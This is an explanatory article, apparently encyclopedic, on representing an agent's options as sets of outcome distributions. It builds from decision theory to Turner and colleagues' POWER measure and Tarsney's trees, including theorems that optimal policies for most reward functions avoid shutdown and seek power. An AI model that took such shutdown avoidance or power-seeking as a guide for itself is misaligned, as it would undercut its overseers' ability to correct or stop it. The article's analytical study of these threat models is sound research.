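# Modeling an agent's options as the set of outcome distributions it can achieve

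## Actions, outcomes and the distributions that connect them

Modeling an agent's options as a set of outcome distributions is a technique from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. AI safety researchers use it to reason about agents whose goals and inner workings they do not know. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company, a robot or a program. For each way the agent could behave, the modeler works out how likely each possible result would be, then keeps those probabilities and drops the behavior that produced them.

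Two papers use this technique to study whether AI systems will tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, and uses it to define a measure called POWER. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) applies it to decision trees. Under the simplest of its definitions, one position confers more power than another if it offers everything the other offers and something more. Both papers rely on a few definitions, most of which are much older than concerns about AI.

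### Actions, policies and outcomes

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* supplies the basic vocabulary. Somebody planning a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are the two acts, or actions. Rain and no rain are the two states, meaning things outside the walker's control that affect how the walk goes. The outcomes are what the walker cares about for its own sake, and there are three of them: dry and unburdened, dry but lugging an umbrella, and wet. (Reinforcement learning researchers use "state" for something else, the situation an agent is currently in. That second sense matters for the Markov models further down.)

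The walker decides once, but most agents decide repeatedly, and their later choices depend on what has happened in the meantime. Describing what they can bring about therefore requires policies rather than single actions. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it might meet. In Tarsney's decision trees, the agent picks a branch at each choice node, chance determines the branch at each chance node with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A policy in such a tree, which Tarsney calls a strategy, assigns to every choice node either an action or a set of odds for choosing among actions. Once the strategy is fixed, every branch has a probability. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in it. Together, these outcome probabilities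 form a distribution that decision theorists call a lottery.

An outcome is one of the ways things can turn out, and the modeler chooses which differences between them to include. A three-outcome model of the walk, for example, leaves out whether the walker met a friend.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across town, and the model has three outcomes: on time, late and lost. A lottery is then a list of three probabilities, in that order, that add up to one.

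Route A crosses a drawbridge. With probability 0.8, the bridge is down and the parcel arrives on time; otherwise the robot waits and the parcel is late. This gives the distribution (0.8, 0.2, 0). Route B runs through a market where crowds delay the robot half the time, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Route C follows the same streets as A with different motor commands, such as driving in reverse, and has the same distribution as A. Under a fourth policy, the robot tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and B on tails. The parcel then arrives on time with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65 and late with probability ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.35.

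| Policy | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Route B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Route C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |

The four policies produce only three distributions, because A and C produce the same one. If the robot has no other policies, these three distributions are its option set. In general, an agent's option set is the set of all outcome distributions its available policies would produce. Route C adds nothing to the robot's set, but the coin toss adds a distribution even though it involves no new movement.

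An agent's option set depends on its position in the decision tree. In Tarsney's trees, every node starts a smaller tree with its own set of available lotteries. If a robot takes route A, finds the bridge up and has no way around it, it has only one lottery left, (0, 1, 0).

If the robot can also use a biased coin, taking route A with any probability p it likes and B otherwise, it can reach every lottery of the form (0.5 + 0.3p, 0.5 − 0.3p, 0). The three separate points then become a line segment from B's lottery to A's. Whenever an agent can randomize freely, its option set is convex, meaning that for any two lotteries in the set, every lottery on the straight line between them is in the set too. For three outcomes, Tarsney pictures all possible lotteries as a triangle whose corners stand for each outcome happening for certain, and an agent's option set as a region inside. The robot's region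 is a segment of the edge that joins "on time" to "late", since none of the policies carries any risk of losing the parcel. The segment stops short of both corners because no policy makes either result certain.

### Utility and expected utility

So far nothing has been better than anything else. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

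EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃

If "on time" has a utility of 1, "late" 0.75 and "lost" 0, route A has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95 and route B has 0.875. The coin toss between them scores 0.9125, halfway between the two, and a mixture of two lotteries can never score higher than the better one. Route C scores 0.95 because it produces the same lottery as A, and expected utility depends only on the lottery. A competitor who wanted the parcel late would have the same option set but might assign 1 to "late" and 0 to the other outcomes, and would then pick B, which would score 0.5 to A's 0.2.

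The figure of 0.75 for "late" comes from a procedure that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The procedure finds the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good as the middle one. If the agent is indifferent between "late" for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of "on time" and a 1/4 chance of "lost", then "late" sits three quarters of the way up the scale. The ends of the scale are arbitrary. If "lost" is set to 1 and "on time" to 5, "late" moves to 4 and the agent's choices stay the same.

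An agent that faces lotteries needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because the spacing of utilities between the best and worst outcomes also affects which action it should take. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 10 for dry and unburdened, 5 for dry with the umbrella, and 0 for wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields an expected 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella yields an expected 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it.

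The usual justification for ranking lotteries by expected utility is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They prove that, when the set of outcomes is finite, an agent's preferences over all lotteries, including mixtures of lotteries, are complete, transitive, continuous and independent exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

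The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has exact versions of the four conditions, which translate easily into parcels:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse option there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given middling one. The method for finding 0.75 relies on this.
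- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two options leaves their order alone. An agent that prefers route A to route B must also prefer a half chance of A to a half chance of B when the other half, in both cases, is a lost parcel. In numbers, it must prefer (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

The example of the robot's coin toss also relied on a technical assumption that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery that the laws of probability reduce it to. "Heads, then route A; tails, then route B" becomes (0.65, 0.35, 0), with no record of the coin toss.

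The theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities are given. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to judge for herself how likely bad weather is. Leonard Savage proved a companion result for such cases in 1954. It shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy a longer list of conditions, they determine both its utilities and the probabilities it acts on. Tarsney simply assumes that his agents maximize expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption, but one about how an agent pursues its goals. It does not restrict which outcomes the agent likes.

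### Markov decision processes and visits

A decision tree comes to an end, but much of reinforcement learning concerns agents that keep acting. The field's standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) sets out a version with five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of moving to each state after taking a given action in a given state, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount rate. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

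Turner and colleagues leave out the reward so that they can study what an environment makes possible before the agent's goal is specified. When they add reward back, it depends only on the state. They also consider only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, whereas Chi and colleagues allow an agent to randomize. This restriction doesn't lower the best achievable score, because a discounted MDP of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy.

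The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later events, so that something t steps from now has weight γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, the present step has weight 1, the next 0.9, and the one after that 0.81. Despite the name, a high discount rate here means a patient agent, because the future keeps most of its weight.

A policy's state-visitation distribution is the expected number of visits it makes to each state, with later visits discounted in this way. In symbols, the entry for state s is

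f(s) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The simplest case is a robot that stays in its charging dock forever. Its discounted visits to the dock total V = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and its visits to every other state total zero. The terms after the first add up to γV, so V = 1 + γV, and therefore V = 1/(1 − γ). This gives 10 discounted visits to the dock at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

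If the robot instead alternates between the dock and the street outside, starting in the dock, the dock gets 1/(1 − γ²) discounted visits and the street gets γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 these are about 5.26 and 4.74, which again add up to 10. The agent is in some state at every step, so each step adds its full weight to some state and the total is always 1/(1 − γ). A state-visitation distribution is therefore not a probability distribution, despite its name, although Chi and colleagues turn their version into one by multiplying it by 1 − γ.

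Their version also differs in counting visits to pairs of state and action. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls the resulting distribution a "footprint" of the policy. One can recover the policy from this distribution. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) does so by dividing the entry for a state and an action by the total for that state, which gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. The distribution contains no information about what the policy would do in states it never visits, so the paper fills in those probabilities arbitrarily. Counts of states alone are not generally enough to recover the policy. Suppose the model's states are street corners. Routes A and C bring the robot to the same corners at the same times with the same probabilities, so their state-visitation distributions are identical, and only a count that includes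 the motor commands would distinguish them.

A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward times its number of visits. Visits weight rewards here just as probabilities weight utilities in an expected utility. At γ = 0.9, a dock with a reward of 1 per step is worth 10 to the parked robot. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward as an instance of maximizing expected utility.

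### Where things end and what happens on the way

A lottery over final outcomes describes where the agent ends up, while a state-visitation distribution describes how often it is in each state, both on the way there and afterwards. Suppose the robot can go from the depot to the customer's door over a bridge or through a tunnel, and then stays at the door. Each route has one intermediate stop and no chance of delay, so both policies give the lottery (1, 0, 0). At γ = 0.9, the bridge policy makes 1 discounted visit to the depot, 0.9 to the bridge and 8.1 to the door. The tunnel policy has the same figures, with the tunnel in place of the bridge. A reward function that penalizes tunnels distinguishes the two policies, but no utility function on the three final outcomes can.

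Discounted visit counts also reflect timing. Adding one more corner to the bridge route lowers the door's count from 8.1 visits to 7.29, even if the parcel still reaches the customer on time. A lottery reflects delay only if the modeler has made "late" an outcome.

If an agent always comes to rest somewhere, one can recover the lottery from the visits by multiplying them by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. On the original bridge route, the door's share is γ², which is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.98 at γ = 0.99. It tends to 1, the probability of ending there, while the shares of the depot and the bridge tend to zero. One cannot recover the visits from the lottery, because the bridge and tunnel routes both give the lottery (1, 0, 0). A robot that circles the town forever has a state-visitation distribution but no final outcome, unless the modeler picks a cutoff.

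Tarsney's agents move through a finite tree and may assign any utilities to the outcomes at the ends of its branches, whereas those of Turner and colleagues move endlessly through a finite set of states and collect a discounted reward at each one. Tarsney names this as the most important difference between the two settings.

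## Why describe an agent by outcome distributions and not by its actions

Tarsney's lotteries and the state-visitation distributions of Turner and colleagues record different things, but both leave out the actions that produced them. The argument for leaving out actions applies to agents that choose by expected utility alone. Such an agent is indifferent between two actions that lead to the same distribution, so the value of a position to it depends only on the distributions it can reach from there.

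### Counting actions

An action's label carries no information about its consequences. "Turn left" might deliver the parcel or drop it in the river, and the list of available actions would be the same either way. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of an agent's options. Routes A and C would count as two options although they produce the same lottery, and a finer steering dial could add thousands more without changing which lotteries the agent can achieve.

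Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. In an appendix, they describe an agent whose number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another to a fourth, and the rest to a fifth. The agent has the same number of actions on both sides, but it can choose among three final states on the right and only two on the left.

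Counting distributions has problems too. An agent that chooses between routes A and B by flipping a biased coin can achieve infinitely many distributions by varying the bias, but none of them improves on the better route. Which differences between option sets matter depends on how an agent would use the sets.

### The best value in an option set

Suppose the robot's utilities are 1 for "on time", 0.4 for "late" and 0 for "lost", so that it minds lateness more than it did with the earlier figure of 0.75. Its expected utilities are then:

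- Route A (and C): 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88
- Route B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70
- Fair coin between A and B: 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.79

The robot will take A or C, so standing at the depot with these options is worth 0.88 to it. In general, the value of an option set L to an agent with utility function u is

V(L, u) = the maximum of p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ over all lotteries p in L

For a fixed utility function, expected utility is linear in the probabilities. In the triangle of all lotteries, the lotteries with the same expected utility therefore lie on a straight line, and different levels of expected utility give parallel lines. If we slide the line towards higher utility, the last point of the option set it touches is the best option, or one of several if they tie.

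Tarsney draws out what this implies for behavior. At a choice node, the agent takes the branch whose option set contains the lottery with the highest expected utility. It therefore has one fixed ranking of positions. That ranking doesn't depend on which alternatives happen to be on offer, on the shape of the rest of the tree or on the agent's own past choices. The same formula works for Markov decision processes, with visits in place of probabilities and rewards in place of utilities. (POWER starts from this maximum and averages it over many reward functions.)

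### Why only the convex hull matters

The formula requires a utility function, but the aim is to reason about agents whose utility function nobody knows. Even so, the only feature of an option set that can matter to any expected-utility maximizer is its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a finite option set, the hull consists of the options and every outcome distribution the agent could get by randomizing among them.

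Two closed option sets have the same best value under every utility function exactly when they have the same convex hull. A set is closed if it includes every lottery that its members come arbitrarily close to. Closedness guarantees that a best option exists, and all finite sets are closed.

We can see why the result holds by giving the robot another route, D, through a freight yard. Nothing delays the robot there, but thieves take one parcel in ten, so D's lottery is (0.9, 0, 0.1). Adding D changes the hull from the line segment between A and B to a small triangle with corners A, B and D.

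One half of the proof follows from the fact that a mixture never scores higher than the best distribution in it. So adding every mixture to an option set never raises the maximum, and the set and its hull have the same best value. Any two sets that share a hull therefore have the same best value.

For the other half, suppose two sets have different hulls. Then some lottery lies in the hull of one set, call it the first, and outside the hull of the other. A straight line (or, with more outcomes, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent) can separate a point from a closed convex set that doesn't contain it. The line's coefficients, with the right sign, give a utility function under which the lottery beats everything in the other set. The lottery is a mixture of options from the first set, so at least one of those options does at least as well, and the first set has the higher best value.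 In the robot's case, one such utility function is that of someone who wants the parcel lost. It assigns 1 to "lost" and 0 to everything else, so the best value is 0 without route D and 0.1 with it.

This is standard convex geometry. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001), an economics paper about people choosing menus of lotteries, has a useful version. It matches each closed convex menu with a function that gives the menu's best value under each utility function. The paper relies on the facts that different menus always have different functions and that one menu contains another exactly when its function is at least as high everywhere.

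We can also rebuild the hull from the best values. For each utility function, we remove every lottery that scores above the best value. The lotteries that remain after we have done this for all utility functions form the hull. For the robot with route D, the highest achievable probability is 0.9 for "on time", 0.5 for "late" and 0.1 for "lost". These three limits rule out most of the big triangle, and other utility functions rule out the remaining lotteries outside the hull.

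For an observer who can't rule out any utility function, the hull is the right amount of detail, because two positions have different hulls exactly when some expected-utility maximizer would value them differently. Turner and colleagues admit only deterministic policies while Tarsney admits randomized ones, but this doesn't change the hull, because randomizing never takes an agent outside the hull of what it could achieve without randomizing.

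### Dominated options

The coin toss between A and B can never be the robot's only best option, because it scores below the better route or, if the routes score equally, ties with both. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, meaning that no goal makes it strictly better than every other option in the set.

An option that involves no coin flip can also be dominated. Suppose the robot can also send the parcel by ferry, with the lottery (0.72, 0.24, 0.04). No other route has this lottery or goes near water, but the robot could get the same lottery by taking A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.4. Under the utilities (1, 0.4, 0), the ferry scores 0.816, behind D at 0.9 and A at 0.88. Under any utilities, at least one of the three routes does at least as well as the ferry, so adding the ferry never increases the expected utility available to a maximizer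 that already has those routes.

In decision theory, "dominated" often describes an option that is worse for everyone who shares some aim. Route B is worse than route A for anyone who wants the parcel on time, but it is not dominated in the sense used here, because the competitor who wants the parcel late would choose it.

Whether an option is dominated depends on what else the agent can do. If the earlier robot, which starts in its dock, can also park in the street, then alternating between the two is dominated. With γ = 0.9, its discounted visits to the dock and the street are (10, 0) if it stays in the dock, (1, 9) if it moves to the street for good, and about (5.26, 4.74) if it alternates. The last is a mixture of the first two, with weights of about 0.47 and 0.53. If the robot can't park in the street and must return to the dock after each visit, alternating is no longer dominated, because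 it is the best way to collect a reward that is only available in the street. Both arrangements occur in the example environment that Turner and colleagues use.

They also prove that deleting all the dominated options from a finite set at once doesn't change its best value for any reward function. This needs a proof because several options might tie for best, and deleting all of them would lower the maximum. At least one of the tied options always stays in the set, because some slight change to the rewards makes it uniquely best, which means it isn't dominated.

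For a finite option set, the undominated options are the corners of the hull. The robot now has six policies (routes A, B, C and D, the coin toss and the ferry), but the hull has only three corners.

### Comparing situations and agents

A wheeled robot chooses motor torques and a drone chooses rotor speeds, so their actions can't be sensibly compared. But both have lotteries over "on time", "late" and "lost", which can be plotted in the same triangle. If the drone's hull contained the robot's, every expected-utility maximizer would do at least as well with the drone's options. If neither hull contains the other, some goals favor the robot and others favor the drone. For example, a drone whose only lottery is (0.95, 0, 0.05) is better for a customer who cares only about punctuality, since the robot's highest probability of arriving on time is 0.9. The same drone is useless to the competitor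 who wants the parcel late, because it has no chance of arriving late.

The same method also works for comparing different positions of a single agent. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gives the example of a shopper who can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. After ending the friendship, the shopper can still do everything except be driven around, so the remaining options are a strict subset of the original ones. Turner says in the interview that his arguments are about maximizing expected utility "over some set of outcome lotteries", so he expects them to extend beyond reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes.

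### Menus and future tastes

Economists arrived at a similar description decades earlier, while studying why people value keeping their options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who first chooses a set of things and later picks one from it. Dekel and colleagues illustrate his theory with a diner who must choose a menu now for a dinner several months away. If she knows she will want fish, a menu of fish and pasta is worth no more to her than a menu of fish alone. If she strictly prefers the two-dish menu to each one-dish menu, she must be unsure what she will want.

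Kreps assumes that she has a consistent ranking of menus and that a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also assumes that if adding some dishes to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu gains her nothing either. When the number of dishes is finite, anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over dishes b on menu x and the sum is over possible future tastes s

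The dishes have different utilities under each taste. For each taste, the diner picks the dish on the menu with the highest utility, and the sum treats all tastes as equally likely. The maximum inside the sum is the robot's best-value formula applied to the menu.

A weakness of Kreps's formula is that very different tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel and colleagues discuss a diner who chooses among menus of up to three dishes and always prefers the longer one. She might have three possible tastes, with utilities for fish, pasta and curry of (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Menus of one, two and three dishes then score 4, 5 and 6. But (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) explain her choices equally well, since longer menus still score higher, at 3, 5 and 6.

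They solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu offers fish and a lottery with equal chances of pasta and curry, and the restaurant could add a second lottery with equal chances of fish and pasta. With the first three tastes, the menu scores 5 with or without the addition. With the other three, the addition raises the score from 4.5 to 5, because a diner with the taste (1, 2, 0) gets 1.5 from the new lottery and only 1 from either original option. Whether she values the addition therefore shows which explanation is wrong. They show that if every possible future taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, her choices among menus determine the set of tastes almost completely.

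The new gamble lies outside the hull of the old menu, but a diner with any of the first three tastes gains nothing from it. So an observer who could rule out enough utility functions could describe an agent's options more coarsely than by their hull.

In one version that Dekel and colleagues study, the diner values a menu by a weighted average of its best expected utility under each of her possible tastes. She must be indifferent between a menu and its convex hull, because randomizing can't raise the best expected utility under any taste. Nehring (1999) applies the same kind of average to choices whose resulting menu depends on chance, much as an agent approaching a chance node averages over the positions it might reach.

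The weights in such an average are hard to interpret as probabilities. If one doubles all the utilities for one taste and halves its weight, every menu's score stays the same, so one can't infer from choices among menus how likely each taste is. Ahn and Sarver later showed that one can recover the probabilities by also observing what people eventually choose from the menu. Measuring optionality by averaging over goals has the same problem, because the result depends on both the probability of each goal and the scale of its utilities, and the modeler has to supply both.

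The diner is unsure about her own tastes, but in the AI case the researcher is unsure about the agent's goal, and the agent itself may have a definite one. A robot whose goal is to deliver the parcel on time gains nothing from extra ways of being late, just as a diner set on fish gains nothing from having pasta on the menu. The researcher can use the economists' formula to calculate how good a position would be on average across the goals an agent might have, but that average doesn't show that any particular agent values flexibility.

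### What the argument assumes

The case for dropping actions and keeping only distributions requires an agent that meets three conditions.

1. It ranks distributions and nothing else. A robot that dislikes driving in reverse would prefer route A to route C, and its option set has no place for that preference unless the modeler makes driving in reverse part of the outcome.

2. It ranks distributions by expected utility. The hull result depends on the formula being linear. Imagine an agent that wants to keep the customer guessing, and so prefers lotteries in which "on time" and "late" are close to equally likely. Offered certain punctuality or certain lateness, it would strictly prefer to toss a coin between them, and deleting the toss as a dominated option would leave it worse off.

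3. It can carry out any policy in the model. In the example with the enormous number of actions, an agent that experiments at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions on the right, so in practice it has one final state to choose there and two on the left. Self-control can fail as well. Dekel and colleagues allow for diners who prefer a shorter menu because they expect to give in to temptation, which the best-value formula rules out, since removing an option can never raise a maximum. Tarsney excludes such cases by assuming that his agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will go on maximizing expected utility at every later choice.

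## Options as state-visitation distributions: the account of Turner and colleagues

An agent that cares only about distributions can judge a state entirely by the distributions it can reach from there. Turner and colleagues build a theory of power on this fact to address a long-running argument about advanced AI. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing equipment to prove a mathematical conjecture. Bostrom's general claim, that some intermediate goals are useful for most final goals, is called instrumental convergence. Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador and others have replied that such worries come from projecting human instincts onto machines.

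In the final version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, Turner and colleagues replace "highly intelligent agent" with "optimal policy" and ask what optimal policies for most reward functions have in common. The answer depends on the environment, and for some environments it can be proved.

### The options at a state

The theory starts from F(s), the set of all state-visitation distributions that the agent's policies produce from state s. The paper's main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down permanently. Left and right each lead through a hall to a room with an upper and a lower state. The agent can enter a room at either state and move between the two, but it can't go back to the hall. In the right room it can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left room it can stay only in the lower state, because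 the upper state leads straight back to the lower one.

F(shutdown) has one member, since every policy leaves the agent where it is. F(lower left) has two, one for resting there and one for alternating with the upper state. F(lower right) has the corresponding two and a third for moving up and resting there. From the start, the agent can achieve eleven distributions: one through shutdown, four through the left room and six through the right. If each possible move counts as one action, 96 deterministic policies produce just these eleven, because policies that differ only in what they do in a room the agent never enters have the same result.

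Only five of the eleven are non-dominated, meaning uniquely best for some reward function at some discount rate. One is shutdown. Two are in the right room, where the agent goes straight to one of the two states and stays there. The other two are in the left room, where the agent either goes straight to the lower state and stays there, or enters at the upper state and returns to it every other step. The remaining six are mixtures of these five.

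With f for a policy's visits and r for the rewards, the policy's value is the product f · r, and the optimal value of a state is

V\*(s) = the maximum of f · r over all f in F(s)

### From optimal value to POWER

Turner and colleagues adopt the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal from a given state, so they average it over a probability distribution of reward functions, which the modeler supplies. In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

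The average optimal value includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which the agent's actions cannot change. POWER therefore subtracts that reward, R(s), from the optimal value.

The average also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, because the total of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), does. After we subtract the agent's initial visit to its current state, the remaining visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) − 1 = γ/(1 − γ), or 9 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings that total back to 1 at every discount rate. With both corrections, the definition is

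POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)] over reward functions

POWER is thus a weighted average of future reward per step, for an agent that does as well as possible at whatever goal it turns out to have. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

### Three values worked out

Once the agent is in the shutdown state, all its future visits are to that state. After rescaling, these visits have a total weight of 1, so the state's POWER is its average reward. That reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so shutdown's POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate.

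From the lower right state, the agent can put all the future weight on the lower state's reward or all of it on the upper state's. Alternating between the states is never better than staying in the one with the larger reward, so the agent picks the larger. The chance that two independent uniform numbers both fall below x is x², which makes the average of the larger one 2/3. For n such numbers, the average of the largest is n/(n + 1). The lower right state therefore has POWER 2/3.

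The lower left state takes a little more algebra. Call the lower state's reward a and the upper state's b. Resting below gives a after rescaling. Alternating has the optimal value (a + γb)/(1 − γ²). Subtracting a and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this into (b + γa)/(1 + γ). Since we can write a as (a + γa)/(1 + γ), the better of the two is

(the larger of a and b, plus γa)/(1 + γ)

The room's layout lets the agent be in whichever state it prefers on odd-numbered steps, but on even-numbered steps it is always in the lower state, whose reward is a. The larger of a and b averages 2/3 and a averages 1/2, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 1.1167/1.9, or about 0.588.

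| State | γ close to 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower left | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Lower right | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that cares only about the next step does equally well in both rooms. The forced returns to the lower left state matter only to an agent that looks further ahead.

Patience can also raise POWER. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post accompanying the paper, Turner (2019) describes an agent that can eat candy now or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. All three endings are permanent. A very impatient agent effectively chooses between the rewards of two states, candy and waiting, so its POWER at the start is about 2/3. A very patient agent effectively chooses among the three endings, which raises its POWER to about 3/4.

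If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, where the limit is 0.1, the upper left state has a POWER of about 0.579 and the state below it has about 0.588. At γ = 0.99, no such pair can differ by more than 0.01. A move that a patient agent can immediately undo therefore hardly affects its POWER, and large changes come from moves that are hard or impossible to undo.

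### Actions that seek power

An action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER at the next state is at least as high. The definition only compares actions. It sets no threshold above which an agent counts as a power-seeker, and a policy can gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next. Turner's companion post describes a clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money. There is no clear answer to whether he gained power, but he sought POWER when he took the money and gave it up when he burned it.

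The comparison also depends on the discount rate. Suppose two roommates agree that one will choose tonight's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The deal gives the first roommate more POWER at low discount rates and the second more at high ones.

We should not expect optimal policies to accumulate POWER indefinitely. An agent that stays at a crossroads forever keeps every road open but never gets the reward at the end of any of them. The theorems therefore concern particular choices, such as the one between the left and right rooms.

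### Swapping the rewards of two states

The values 0.5, 0.588 and 0.667 are for uniformly distributed rewards, and other distributions can reverse their order. If we are certain that the agent gets a reward of 1 in shutdown and 0 everywhere else, shutdown has the highest possible POWER and the right room has none. Earlier versions of the paper excluded such cases by assuming that the rewards of all states were independent and had the same distribution. In the 2021 version, Turner and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how the comparison changes when rewards are swapped between states.

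Swapping "lower left" with "lower right" and "upper left" with "upper right" turns the two options at the lower left state into resting in the lower right state and alternating between the two right-hand states. Both belong to F(lower right), which also has a third member. In the paper's terms, F(lower right) contains a copy of F(lower left). In general, one set contains a copy of another if relabeling the states can turn the second set into a subset of the first. Applying the relabeling twice must restore the original labels, as it does with a swap.

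Suppose a reward function R gives the lower left state a higher value than the lower right state. For example, if R assigns 1 to both left-hand states and 0 to the rest, then at γ = 0.9 the lower left state is worth 10 and the lower right state 0. Let R′ be R with the rewards of the left-hand and right-hand states swapped. In the example, R′ makes the lower left state worth 0 and the lower right state 10.

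This reversal happens for every R that favors the lower left state. Anything the agent can do there under R has a counterpart at the lower right that earns the same under R′. So the lower right state is worth at least as much under R′ as the lower left state was under R. For the same reason, the lower left state is worth no more under R′ than the lower right state was under R. Putting these together,

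left under R′ ≤ right under R < left under R ≤ right under R′

Each reward function that favors the left therefore has a counterpart that favors the right. No two share a counterpart, because swapping the rewards back recovers the original. But some reward functions favor the right both before and after the swap. For example, if both upper states have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0, the swap leaves the rewards unchanged, and at γ = 0.9 the lower right state is worth 9 while the lower left is worth about 4.74.

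### Counting relabelings as votes

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions we can get by rearranging its values among the states. If eight states all have different rewards, the orbit contains 40,320 reward functions. A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which we get by relabeling the states in the same way.

Turner and colleagues say that one state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give strictly more POWER to the first state as to the second. They compare this to a vote in which ties count for neither side. In the pairing of reward functions, each one that favors the other option set is matched with one that favors the set with the copy, so the set with the copy is favored at least as often. The same argument works for distributions over reward functions.

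"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English, since a tie in every orbit would satisfy the definition. The stronger theorems add that the reverse statement is false, so the favored side wins in at least one orbit and loses in none.

A smaller example shows an outright win. Suppose a robot can settle permanently in one of three states (shutdown, its dock or the depot) and is so patient that only the reward where it settles matters. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them:

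| Shutdown | Dock | Depot | Best place to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Dock |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Dock |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Depot |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Depot |

Avoiding shutdown is better in four of the six rows. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the dock turns the two rows where shutdown is best into the two where the dock is best. The swap turns the two depot rows into each other, and avoiding shutdown is better in both, so they make up the difference between four rows and two. With k other places to settle and no equal rewards, avoiding shutdown is better in k/(k + 1) of the rows, or 99% if k is 99.

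The result holds for any three distinct numbers. It doesn't require the observer to be uncertain about the agent's goal, because one can count the relabelings of any single reward function. When the rewards of all states are independent and have the same distribution, relabeling leaves the distribution unchanged. The distribution is then the only member of its orbit, so it must agree with the theorem. This is why the three uniform values, 1/2, 0.588 and 2/3, are in the order the theory predicts.

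### What the theorems require

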